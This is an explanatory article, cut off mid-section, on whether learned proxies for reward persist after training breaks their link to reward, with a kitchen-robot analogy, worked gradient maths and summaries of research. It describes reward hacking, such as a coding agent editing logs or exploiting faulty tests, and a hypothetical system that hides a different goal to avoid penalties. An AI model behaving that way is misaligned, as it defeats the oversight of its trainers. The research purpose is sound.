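# Do proxies for reward persist in trained models after the correlation is broken?

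## What a proxy feature is and how its link to reward can break

In machine learning, a proxy feature is anything that correlates with reward (or the correct label) during training, although the designers did not intend to reward it. The core feature is the one they did intend to reward, and it continues to predict reward when circumstances change. Models can come to rely on a proxy because it may work just as well during training. It is hard to determine what happens to that reliance once the proxy stops predicting reward, because "the model no longer acts on the proxy" and "the proxy is no longer in the model" are different claims that need different evidence.

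### How training shapes a model

A neural network is a program that consists of layers of simple connected units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a factor, adds up the results and passes the sum on through a simple function. Those factors are the network's weights. They start out random, and the usual procedure for improving them is gradient descent. A computer runs the network on a batch of examples and expresses how badly it did in one number, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

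new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

In supervised learning, the loss compares the network's output with a known correct answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about learning algorithms, describes reinforcement learning as an agent learning to maximize a numerical reward through repeated trial and error. Instead of a known answer, this training uses a grader that scores each attempt, and the update makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. The grader can be a suite of tests for computer code, a reward model (a second network trained to predict human ratings), an evaluator or a monitor. Many current language models go through both kinds of training, first on vast amounts of internet text and then with reinforcement learning for skills such as mathematics and coding.

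A training update depends on what the model did and what score followed, not on why the model did it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a theoretical paper on the goals that trained models may acquire, gives a toy example in which a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and nothing else turns the lamp on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will press equally often and earn equal reward. Their behaviour therefore can't distinguish the two objectives, though the data could in principle, because reward arrives with the light, well after the press.

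### A robot, a sink and a window

Suppose a company trains a kitchen robot to put dishes in the sink. A scale under the basin gives a reward of 1 for each dish that comes to rest there, and the scale works perfectly. But in every training kitchen, the sink is under a window. The sink is the core feature and the window is a proxy feature. By the end of training, the robot delivers dishes reliably, and nobody watching can tell whether it uses the sink, the window, or both to decide where to go.

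Then a customer buys the robot for a kitchen with the sink in the middle of the room, away from the window. This is distribution shift, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines as a systematic difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. A robot that steers by the sink still takes the plates to the right place, but one that steers by the window carries them past the sink, avoids the cat, and drops them on the floor under the window.

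Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) name two preconditions for this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but stop correlating with it later. They point out that both conditions are weak. The robot meets them easily, and so does a video-game agent that runs to the end of the level, where the coin always was during training.

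We therefore can't tell from good training scores what a model will do in deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), gives this as the main reason to study what motivates a model, since models that behave identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) imagine an extreme case in which two systems look the same in training, but one does what its designers intend and the other pursues a different goal, which it hides because it is smart enough to know that showing it would bring a penalty.

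Greater skill makes this failure worse. A capable robot breaks the whole set of plates, which would have stayed on the table if the robot had been clumsy and stalled in the doorway. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) extends the point to systems that plan ahead: if the reward model guiding the planning has a systematic bias, better predictions about the world could make the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

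### Three ways to break the correlation

Breaking the correlation means changing the data or the reward so that the proxy feature no longer predicts reward. Experimenters do this in three main ways, and a finding from one may not hold for the others.

In a frozen test, the engineers stop training and put the robot in kitchens where the sink is somewhere else. Because the weights cannot change, a robot that goes to the window will keep going there even if it breaks plates every time. Langosco and colleagues call their version a zero-shot protocol because the agent has never encountered the altered environment. The test shows which rule the robot follows after training, but not how it would respond to correction.

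For that, the engineers need continued training, which means they keep updating the robot's weights in the new kitchens with the scale still running. Dishes under the window now earn 0 and dishes in the sink earn 1. (If the fault had been in the scale, they would repair it and continue training in the same way.) A problem specific to reinforcement learning is that the robot's own actions generate its training data. If it always goes to the window and never drops a plate in the sink, every attempt earns 0, so no action scores better than any other and the habit can outlast a long stretch of training. When a proxy survives continued training, one therefore has to check how often the model tried anything else.

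The engineers could instead mix a few exceptions into the training kitchens from the first day. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), a study of classifiers, varies the share of exceptions. The core feature and the proxy (which the paper calls a "spurious feature") each take the value +1 or −1, and the label always equals the core feature. A training example is drawn with probability λ from the cases where the two features agree, and with probability 1 − λ from the cases where they disagree. At λ = 1 there are no exceptions, at λ = 0.95 five examples in a hundred go against the proxy, and at λ = 0.5 the proxy carries no information about the label. Including exceptions from the start tests whether they prevent the robot from learning to steer by windows. Even if they do, adding the same few kitchens a year later might not undo the habit once it has formed.

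A frozen test is hard to distinguish from continued training when a system never stops learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats all of such a system's past experience as training data and the present moment as the test. On this view, each new setting, such as an unfamiliar kitchen, is a frozen test until the system's next update.

### Three measures of persistence

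The obvious way to test for persistence is to put the sink and the window in different places and count how often the robot goes to the window. If the proxy still steers the robot, that is behavioural persistence. The count depends on which kitchens are tested. A robot might go to the sink whenever it can see one but go to the window in a dim or cluttered room, and a tester who used only bright, tidy kitchens would miss this.

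Latent persistence means that the proxy no longer steers behaviour but an experimenter can still read it out of the model or elicit it. Qiu and colleagues have a neat way of separating what drives a network's output from what the network stores. For the output, they average

f(x) · sgn(h(x))

over balanced data, in which the core feature and the proxy agree half the time. Here f(x) is the value of the feature and sgn(h(x)) is the network's answer, so 1 means that the answer always matches the feature and 0 means that it matches no more often than chance. For storage, they retrain only the last layer to report the feature, leave everything before it alone, and compute the same average again. They call the result the decoded correlation. In principle a network can score near 0 for the proxy on the plain measure and near 1 on the decoded one.

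An experimenter can also question a language model directly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) do this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, which concerns models that learn to exploit faulty coding tests. They show the model a fixed solution, ask it whether the solution is correct and whether the grader would accept it, and have other models rate the answers.

If a decoder finds the window's position in the robot's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), that is weak evidence of a leftover habit, because any robot with a working camera has to represent windows somehow, if only to avoid hitting them. The decoder's result needs a control, such as the result from an equally good robot that never trained in kitchens where windows predicted reward.

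Relapse speed is how fast the old behaviour returns when the proxy leads to reward again, compared with how fast the model first learned it. This is close to Shah and colleagues' provisional definition of a capability, under which a model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to training from scratch. To measure relapse in the robot, the engineers would return it to the old kitchens and periodically pause for a frozen test with the sink and the window apart. Watching it in the old kitchens wouldn't show which rule it was following, since both lead to the same spot. The control matters again, because a robot that already knows how to grip and carry will pick up any dish-related habit faster than an untrained one.

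The three measures can give conflicting results for the same robot. Say the company retrains it for a month in kitchens with the sink in the middle, and it then goes to the sink every time. Counting plates alone would suggest that the proxy is gone. But a decoder detects the window more accurately in this robot than in the control robot, and back in the old kitchens the window habit returns after 500 attempts, while the control robot needs 6,000 to acquire it. In another case, retraining might alter the window's trace enough that a simple decoder misses it, but leave the weights so close to their old values that the habit still returns quickly.

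### Where a proxy sits in the chain of causes

Proxies also differ in how they come to correlate with reward, and this affects what it takes to break the correlation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the Alignment Forum post that preceded the clarification, maps these relationships by placing each thing a model might pursue on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

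Some proxies are earlier causes of reward. No dish reaches the sink unless the robot first lifts it off the table, so a robot that pursues lifting will mostly do its job in training. The link breaks when it discovers that it can put a plate down and lift it again. *Risks from Learned Optimization* has a cleaning robot with the same flaw: it maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, and given the chance it scatters the dust back so that it can sweep again. (The paper's term for this is "side-effect alignment", because the clean floor is a side effect of the sweeping.)

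The window is a different case, because being near it produces no reward. Going to that wall brings the robot to both the window and the sink, so the two share a cause and neither causes the other. Similarly, a dish landing in the basin causes both the clink of china on steel and the reading on the scale. Pursuing such a side effect earns reward only as long as the easiest way to get it is through the shared cause. If the robot has a spoon to bang on the basin, it can produce the clink without putting any dishes there. The behavioral selection post gives the example of a coding agent that pursues the reward figure stored in the log files. Passing the tests raises both the logged figure and the reward that training uses, but editing the log raises only the figure, so training does not reinforce the editing.

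The last proxy is the grader's verdict itself, here the reading on the scale. The engineers cannot make this proxy stop predicting reward, because it is the reward. They can only break the link between the verdict and the task they intended. If they swap the scale for a better one, a robot whose behaviour depends on what the scale will register adjusts to the new scale. A model that conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards is reward-seeking. This requires a model that can form such beliefs, so the idea suits a language model better than a dish robot. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family of motivations that aim at whatever gives them influence over the model's later behaviour, or at something just upstream of that. The behavioral selection post uses "motivation" to describe a pattern of inputs and outputs, and makes no claim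 about a distinct part inside the network that holds beliefs or desires.

### Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The robot at the window is an example, because the scale's readings produced reward only for dishes in the sink. Shah and colleagues set three conditions: in the new situation, the model still has the abilities that the intended task requires, its behaviour does not fit the intended goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. A robot that jams in the doorway fails the third condition, so it counts as capability misgeneralization instead. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, so it can apply to the known examples even though *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* cautions that nobody can yet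 show conclusively that they involve a learned goal.

Reward hacking is earning reward through a flaw in how it is computed, without doing the intended task. If the scale registers any weight, a robot can earn reward by leaning on the basin and leaving the dishes on the table. It can do this in the training kitchen, with no distribution shift. Beigi and colleagues use R for the score used in training and R* for the score on the intended task, which the model never receives as a training signal. They count an output as a hack when it scores high on R (R ≥ τ_R) and low on R* (R* ≤ τ_G). *Correlated Proxies* instead defines reward hacking by correlation. The flawed score tracks the true one for the behaviour of some baseline model, but this correlation breaks down once optimization against the flawed score begins. In that literature, "proxy" means the whole flawed score, whereas a proxy feature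 is something a model can learn to rely on even when the score is perfect.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a model can have both failures at once. They can also be hard to tell apart from the outside, and a robot that puts plates on the windowsill might have either. If the sill rested on the same scale as the basin, so that plates there would have scored in training, the robot is exploiting a flaw in its reward. If plates there would have scored nothing, it has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The engineers would repair the scale in the first case and vary the training kitchens in the second. In both cases the habit has already formed, so further training has to start from weights that contain it.

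## Theory: when gradient descent keeps a proxy and when it removes it

The effect of further training on an established proxy depends on the gradient that reaches the proxy's weights. In a model with only two weights, one can calculate this gradient by hand and show that one kind of retraining removes the proxy while another leaves it unchanged.

### A model with two weights

Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often. The core feature equals y and the proxy feature equals 3y, so in training either one gives the answer away, and the proxy does so in bigger numbers. (Think of a photograph in which the background covers far more pixels than the animal.) A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

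output = a · core + b · proxy = (a + 3b) · y

The loss is half the squared error, which on this data comes to ½(1 − a − 3b)². Write e for the shortfall 1 − a − 3b. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that training time t runs continuously. It changes the two weights at the rates

da/dt = e and db/dt = 3e

The proxy weight moves three times as fast only because its feature is three times as large. Both weights start at zero, so b always equals 3a. The shortfall shrinks as exp(−10t), and training ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The core feature then contributes 0.1y to the output and the proxy contributes 0.9y, or 90%.

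The data also allow a solution that ignores the proxy, because any weights with a + 3b = 1 give zero loss, including a = 1 and b = 0. Gradient flow keeps 3a − b constant on this data, so where it ends depends on where it starts. A model that started at a = 1 and b = 0 would have no error to correct and would never pick up the proxy. A model that starts at zero ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights, which relies mostly on the proxy because a larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same output.

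If the proxy is reversed to −3y in a frozen test, the output is 0.1y − 0.9y = −0.8y, which has the wrong sign on every example. The core feature still predicts the label perfectly, but the proxy's contribution to the output is nine times as large.

### Misleading proxies and absent proxies

Suppose the engineers continue training from these weights on data in which the proxy is +3 or −3 at random, whatever the label. The average loss becomes ½(1 − a)² + 4.5b², which splits into a part for each weight, and the solutions are

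b = 0.3 · exp(−9t) and a = 1 − 0.9 · exp(−t)

The proxy weight halves every 0.08 units of time, while the core weight needs 0.69 units to cover half of its remaining distance to 1. The proxy's size makes it quick both to learn and to unlearn. The model stops making mistakes at about t = 0.15, when the core's contribution overtakes the proxy's, but the proxy weight b is still 0.076, a quarter of its old value. Someone who counted only wrong answers would therefore conclude too early that the proxy was gone.

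Suppose instead that the engineers set the proxy to zero throughout the new data. The gradient for a weight is the error times that weight's own feature, so b stays at exactly 0.3 throughout training, while a climbs along the same curve as before. The loss on the new data goes to zero, and the model appears fixed. If the proxy then returns with its sign reversed (−3y), the fully trained model outputs y − 0.9y = 0.1y, which has the correct sign but only a small margin. If training stopped before about t = 2.2, the sign is wrong. A slightly stronger reversed proxy (−4y) makes even the fully trained model wrong, and on an example where the core feature is missing, the output depends entirely on the proxy.

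Unlearning a proxy therefore requires examples in which the proxy is present and misleading. In a model of this kind, a month of training in windowless basements would not change the kitchen robot's reliance on windows, however many dishes it delivered there. The robot would need to train in kitchens where the sink is away from the window.

Reversing the proxy on every example does not remove the model's reliance on it either, because a proxy that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. Gradient flow then ends at a = 0.28 and b = −0.24, so 72% of the model's output still comes from the proxy, now with the opposite sign. If the old correlation returned, every answer would be wrong again.

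Most real data lies between these cases. If the proxy agrees with the label with probability p, where p is strictly between 0 and 1, only the weights a = 1 and b = 0 minimize the loss, and gradient flow eventually reaches them. This can take a long time when the proxy rarely disagrees with the label. The slower part of the process runs at rate 1 with a random proxy, at 0.17 when the proxy disagrees on 5% of examples, and at 0.036 when it disagrees on 1%, which is 28 times slower than with a random proxy.

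In the same model, finishing the retraining with a random proxy prevents relapse. The weights end at a = 1 for the core feature and b = 0 for the proxy, so no error is left to push b up if the proxy starts to predict the label again. If retraining stops early, at t = 0.5, b has already fallen to 0.003, but a has only reached 0.45. When the old correlation returns, b climbs back to 0.16 and the proxy supplies about half of the output. This relapse is due far more to the unfinished learning of the core feature than to any remnant of the proxy.

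### What logistic loss changes

Classifiers and language models usually train on logistic loss or its multiclass version rather than squared error. Let m be the label times the output, so that m is large when the model is confidently right and very negative when it is confidently wrong. The logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), and each example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)). That factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided (m = 0), 0.993 when it is wrong at m = −5, and 0.007 when it is right at m = 5.

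Examples on which a proxy causes confident errors therefore push hard, and they correct the worst of the damage quickly. But the push fades once the answers are right, and this is where a proxy can linger. Take training data in which it agrees with the label with probability p, and write s for its contribution to the output (3b in the example). For confident answers the push is roughly exp(−m). The agreeing examples drive s upwards with force p · exp(−(a + s)) and the exceptions drive it downwards with force (1 − p) · exp(−(a − s)). The two forces balance at

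s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

With 5% exceptions, the proxy's weight levels off at 1.47. The core weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time, so the proxy's contribution shrinks slowly relative to the core's. After 1,000 units of time, the core contributes about 6.1 to the output and the proxy contributes 24% as much, falling to 11% after a million units.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove the general version of this for linear classifiers. They consider only tasks that should be easy, in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the proxy has only two values. Under exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss, the ratio of the proxy's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only as 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that grows with p and is zero at p = ½. They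 attribute this slow decay to the first steps of training, when all examples have about the same loss and the updates therefore add up the correlations in the data. By the time the gradients could undo this "absorbed" correlation, they are already shrinking.

To check the effect in real networks, they made two copies of a set of images, one in which the proxy agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplication adds no new images, so it cannot change which boundary separates the classes best, only how often each example contributes to the gradient. The networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the proxy.

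Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a case in which a classifier keeps the proxy however long it trains. They observed that fitting more images with the core features alone takes larger weights, presumably because a bigger sample contains more images that are hard to classify. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the proxy for the many examples where it works and the core features for the few exceptions. With unlimited training on separable data, a linear classifier trained with logistic loss tends towards the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights, and that solution includes the proxy. They prove that the proxy weight is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. If r is 0.04, the proxy weight is at least 0.6, against a required margin of 1. They also show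 that linear classifiers do not come to rely on the proxy in easy tasks that have neither this imbalance in weight size nor the imbalance in frequency.

The proxy also slows learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues consider a network in which one part has learned the best proxy-only answer and the rest has learned nothing yet. The gradient on the core weights is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation, where λ is the share of examples on which the proxy and the core feature agree. This factor is 0.19 at λ = 0.95 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99, because the network already gets most examples right and those examples add little to the gradient.

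They then calculate the best size for the proxy's contribution, given the network's confidence on the core feature. With no core learning, the best value is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.94 at λ = 0.95, and it falls as confidence rises. Solving their loss function for large confidence gives a limit of half the starting value, the same 1.47 as above, rather than the zero stated in the paper. With either limit, no finite training run removes the proxy.

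### What weight decay changes

Weight decay shrinks every weight at a rate proportional to its size, say κ times the weight. Of the effects considered here, it is the only one that acts on a proxy that is absent from the data. In the worked example, b would shrink as 0.3 · exp(−κt) on such data. With κ = 0.01, this is 900 times slower than the decay that misleading examples produce.

When the proxy is still right on most of the data, weight decay helps preserve it. Weight decay penalises large weights, and a large feature produces more output per unit of weight. With squared loss and a proxy that is wrong on 5% of examples, the proxy weight eventually goes to zero without weight decay, but it settles at 0.015 with κ = 0.01 and at 0.10 with κ = 0.1. At κ = 0.1, the proxy supplies 0.30 of the output and the core feature 0.67. Raising weight decay therefore helps remove only proxies that no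 longer appear or no longer predict anything. In experiments on Boolean features, Qiu and colleagues likewise found that strongly correlated proxies persisted in networks trained with regularization.

### How policy gradients assign credit

Policy-gradient methods are a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The model samples each action from its current probabilities, and the update changes those probabilities based on the scores. Each action has a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

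*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the expected update for one action's logit in one situation. Up to a constant, it is the product of how often the model gets into the situation, how probable the action is there, and the action's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the model's average behaviour in that situation. If any of these is zero, so is the update. Training only in bright kitchens therefore doesn't correct a habit that appears only in dim ones, which is another form of the absent proxy.

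On average, training neither strengthens nor removes a habit that has no effect on reward, even if the habit often precedes reward. Suppose the robot taps the counter before lifting a plate in eight of ten attempts, the tapping has its own logit, and every attempt earns a reward of 1. Each attempt with a tap raises that logit by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and each attempt without one lowers it by 0.8, so the eight rises cancel the two falls. Individual batches still move the logit at random, and these moves can add up to a large change.

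The cancellation fails when the habit shares its parameters with a useful behavior. Let a single weight w control both tapping and gripping, so that each occurs with the same probability p, which increases with w. If gripping adds r to the reward and tapping subtracts c, the expected update to w is (r − c) · p(1 − p). Tapping therefore becomes more common whenever c < r, even though it never improves an attempt. A separate weight that affected only tapping would receive an expected update of −c · p(1 − p), which could reduce tapping without reducing gripping. If tapping doesn't affect the reward (c = 0), this update is zero, and tapping stays at whatever level it reached as gripping was learned.

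Now give the habit its own logit again and let it cost something. If tapping happens with probability p and costs c each time, its logit falls at the rate

c · p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the rate is 0.25c and at p = 0.99 it is 0.0099c, about 25 times slower. The rate depends on both factors because the habit has to occur for its effect on reward to appear, and it has to be left out sometimes to provide a comparison. With c = 0.1 and a step size of 1, getting the habit from 0.9 down to 0.5 takes about 130 average updates. From 0.99 it takes about 1,080, and from 0.999 about 10,000. The formula is symmetrical, so progress is also slow once the habit is rare. Going from 0.5 down to 0.01 takes about another 1,080 updates, so a test after retraining may well find an occasional tap.

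Reinforcement learning researchers call this policy saturation. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) gives three causes: the environment can change after the policy has settled, pretraining on a slightly different task can leave the policy favouring the wrong action, or noisy updates can push it there. In the paper's example, three actions have rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy always takes the first. The usual update then has zero mean and zero variance, even when the rewards are noisy, so the policy cannot drift away by chance. A softmax policy never reaches a probability of exactly 1, but close to 1 both quantities are tiny. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation in which a badly initialised policy, updated with the exact gradient, spent about eight million iterations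 near an inferior action before leaving it.

Several remedies exist, and they affect a proxy differently. An entropy bonus rewards the model for varying its choices. In the same simulation, a tapping habit at p = 0.99 that lowers reward by 0.1 initially falls about ten times as fast with a bonus of strength 0.2 as it does without one. But the bonus rewards variety whether or not the action is right, so the habit ends up at 38%, and a habit that doesn't affect reward ends up at 50%. Garg and colleagues object to such bonuses because they can change which policy counts as best.

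Natural policy gradients rescale each update according to how much it changes the policy. In the tapping example, this cancels the factor p(1 − p), so the logit falls at the steady rate c and p drops from 0.99 to 0.5 in 46 updates instead of 1,080. Garg and colleagues propose another method, which keeps updates noisy when the policy is nearly certain so that it can move away from a bad action. Both methods address habits that lower the score. If a habit doesn't affect the score, faster descent makes no difference because there is no gradient to follow.

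### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, gradient descent favoured the proxy because it was three times as large. In practice, it more often favours proxies because they are simple. The colour of a background, for example, is easier to compute than the shape of an animal. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions first, which is called simplicity bias. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers one account of this bias for several kinds of network. It defines a solution as simple if a few hidden units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) can express it. In this account, training slows near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but not at its minimum, then moves to a more complex solution and slows again.

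Adding a layer to the worked example shows why depth strengthens the preference. Each weight becomes a product of two weights, as in a two-layer network, and both products start at 0.01. Each product now grows in proportion to its own current size as well as to its feature, so an early lead compounds. By the end of training, the proxy supplies 97% of the output, up from 90% without the added layer. When the products start at 0.001, it supplies 99.3%.

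Depth also slows the unlearning. Once the proxy is random, its weight decays roughly as 1/(18t) rather than exponentially, because the gradient shrinks along with the weight. The core weight barely grew earlier, so it has to grow from 0.03. The mistakes stop at about t = 0.87, compared with 0.15 in the one-layer model. At t = 10, a small proxy weight (0.006) remains, while the one-layer model's is negligible.

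Networks with nonlinear units can likewise rely on one feature and ignore the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks were trained on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. Their performance stayed perfect when all the complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when only the simplest one was. This is expected when the simplest feature has no exceptions in the training data, because the network can reduce the loss without learning a second feature. Even when there are exceptions, the imbalance appears early in training. According to a lemma in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), gradient descent at first learns the spurious feature very quickly and the core feature hardly at all.

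More data can reverse the preference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + N × (extra bits per label because the rule is imperfect)

where N is the number of examples. Say a colour rule takes 100 bits and wastes half a bit per label, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. Colour is cheaper up to N = 1,800, and shape is cheaper beyond that. Exceptions raise the waste of the colour rule, so they bring the switch forward.

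A test of this used images of handwritten digits in which the digit's shape determined the label, its colour was a simple proxy, and a small watermark was a complicated one. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. At intermediate amounts of data, a bias towards simplicity kept the networks relying on shape rather than the watermark. With more data from the same sources, they switched to the watermark, which predicted the label better but took more data to memorise.

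These switches are not cases of unlearning, because Marty and colleagues trained a fresh network from random weights for each amount of data. Their curve shows which feature a newly trained network will rely on. A network that already depends on colour and then receives more data starts from different weights, and in the two-weight model the starting point alone determined which perfect solution training reached. The theory also assumes that the rules use entirely separate features and that the network switches abruptly from one to the other, whereas the networks in the experiment switched gradually and used some of both features around the switch.

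Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from, and the answer affects what could weaken it. According to *SimBa*'s (2024) review of earlier work, researchers first attributed it mainly to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss, and later also to architectural components such as normalization layers and residual connections. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes evidence for the architectural view, namely that the functions that occur most often among random weights that fit the training data are also the ones gradient descent tends to find.

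The optimizer also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient flow with a spectral version, a simplified model of the recent optimizer Muon. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, ordinary gradient flow learns the components of the task one at a time, strongest first, and takes time proportional to 1/s to get past the saddle point for a component of strength s. The spectral version learns all components at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first. A strong proxy would lose its head start under such an optimizer, but that is no reason to expect it to vanish. The paper also describes simplicity bias as often necessary, because it makes training proceed from easy to hard.

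### Where the calculations stop applying

The two-weight model's result for absent proxies depends on having one weight per feature. In a deep network, many features share weights, so training on data without the proxy can accidentally disturb the proxy's pathway or strengthen it, as the shared weight did for the tapping. None of the theorems above predicts which will happen in a given network. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the network divides into one group of neurons for the core feature and another for the proxy. Their experiments support this division, but they expect it to be hard to prove. Under their assumptions, a proxy neuron with large enough weights receives no gradient towards the core feature, so it takes up capacity that a small network might need.

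The starting point also differs, because the calculations begin with weights at or near zero, while a language model begins reinforcement learning with weights that already encode many features. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the network already encodes part of what is needed to describe them. In the two-weight model, a large initial core weight has a similar effect and leaves less error for the proxy to reduce. Pretraining can also make the proxy easier to learn, and then the outcome depends on whether it helped the proxy or the core feature more.

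## Experiments on classifiers trained with a misleading feature

Qiu and colleagues based their assumption of separate proxy and core neurons on experiments that tracked both features during training on artificial data. Artificial data let them set how hard each feature was to learn, which they couldn't do with photographs because nobody can say how much harder it is to recognise a duck than a lake.

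### Two parities in one string

Each example is a string of +1s and −1s. In the main task, the proxy is the product of four positions in the string, the core feature is the product of ten others, and the remaining positions are noise. Mathematicians call such a product a parity and the number of positions its degree. Flipping any one of the ten core positions flips the label, and knowing only nine of them doesn't help predict it, so a network can't learn the core feature one position at a time. Parities become exponentially harder for gradient descent to learn as their degree grows. The correlation strength λ is the share of examples on which the two features agree. Here it is 0.9, so the proxy, which is easier to learn, gives the right label 90% of the time.

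The proxy has a large advantage at the start of training. Qiu and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly the first gradient distinguishes each feature's positions from the noise. By this formula, for degrees 4 and 10, the proxy's signal is stronger by a factor that grows roughly as the cube of the string's length.

They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on a fresh batch of strings at every step, so it could not memorise examples. During training they measured how well its answers matched each feature, and they used the decoded correlation to track what the hidden layer stored. A high value means that a weighted sum of the hidden neurons can recover the proxy. Parities suit this measure better than photographs do because a weighted sum of 100 untrained neurons should recover almost nothing about a product of four positions, so anything the decoder finds was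 probably learned in training.

The network first learned to answer using the proxy alone and learned the core feature later. To see what causes the delay, Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95. Simpler proxies caused longer delays, but even a proxy almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. Training time changed little with the strength of the correlation up to a threshold, then rose steeply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

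The networks learned the proxy and the core feature in largely separate neurons. Some neurons developed large weights on the proxy's four positions, and nearly all of them kept those weights to the end of training. The core feature developed in other neurons, which had never concentrated on the proxy. Image classifiers have no such labelled positions, so the researchers fitted two new last layers to them, one for each feature. Very few neurons had large weights in both layers.

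The proxy neurons remained after the network had learned the core feature. At high λ, the decoded correlation and the total weight of the proxy neurons in both layers stayed high through long training. At λ of about 0.6, both measures declined as the core feature became dominant.

Whether a network clearly learns the proxy first and the core feature second depends on the task. Qiu and colleagues also used "staircase" functions, which add up products of one position, two positions, three positions and so on, so that the easy terms help with the hard ones. On these functions, the network learned both features at the same time. This affects repair methods such as Just Train Twice, which look for the exceptions among the mistakes of a briefly trained model. On the staircase data, they identified the exceptions poorly, and giving more weight to the examples they picked did not improve accuracy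 on the worst group.

### Retention while the proxy still predicts the label

Because λ never changed during a run, the proxy that the network retained was still right 90% of the time on the last batch, so keeping it lowered the loss. The analysis of the linear model under logistic loss predicts that the network will keep the proxy as long as it is less than fully confident in the core feature. The experiment therefore shows that learning a perfect feature doesn't displace an imperfect one that still helps, but it doesn't test whether a proxy persists after it stops helping.

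The runs at λ = 0.6 come closer to that question, and the stored proxy faded in them. But those networks had trained at 0.6 from the first batch, so the proxy never became as strong in them as it does at 0.9. A network that learned at 0.9 and then switched to 0.5 would start retraining with many more established proxy neurons.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a core feature that is a parity of degree 2 and a proxy that is a single position. They prove that if exceptions are rare enough, a network given as many examples as it would need to learn the core feature alone still gets nearly every exception wrong. For more common exceptions, they rely on simulations. In these, the proxy weights grew, overshot and then shrank, which let several neurons learn the core feature after about 500 steps. The two features again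 ended up in separate neurons, and the network did not fully forget the proxy.

They also give a simplified equation for one neuron. Before the core feature arrives, the neuron's proxy weight settles at

√ln((1 − q)/q)

where q is the share of exceptions (LaBonte and Muthukumar write λ for this share, the reverse of Qiu and colleagues' usage). The weight is 1.48 with 10% exceptions and 0.64 with 40%. Their analysis stops short of q = 0.5, but putting that value into the equation gives a resting weight of zero, with the proxy's contribution to the output shrinking roughly as 2/t. If that holds in a full network, balanced data should wear the proxy down, though slowly. And a network that already answers correctly from the core feature would produce smaller gradients, so the wear would be slower still.

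### Retraining only the last layer

A balanced data set breaks the correlation and can change a classifier's behaviour within minutes. The best-known demonstration is *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). One of its test cases is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures. Only 56 training pictures show a waterbird on land, compared with 1,057 on water.

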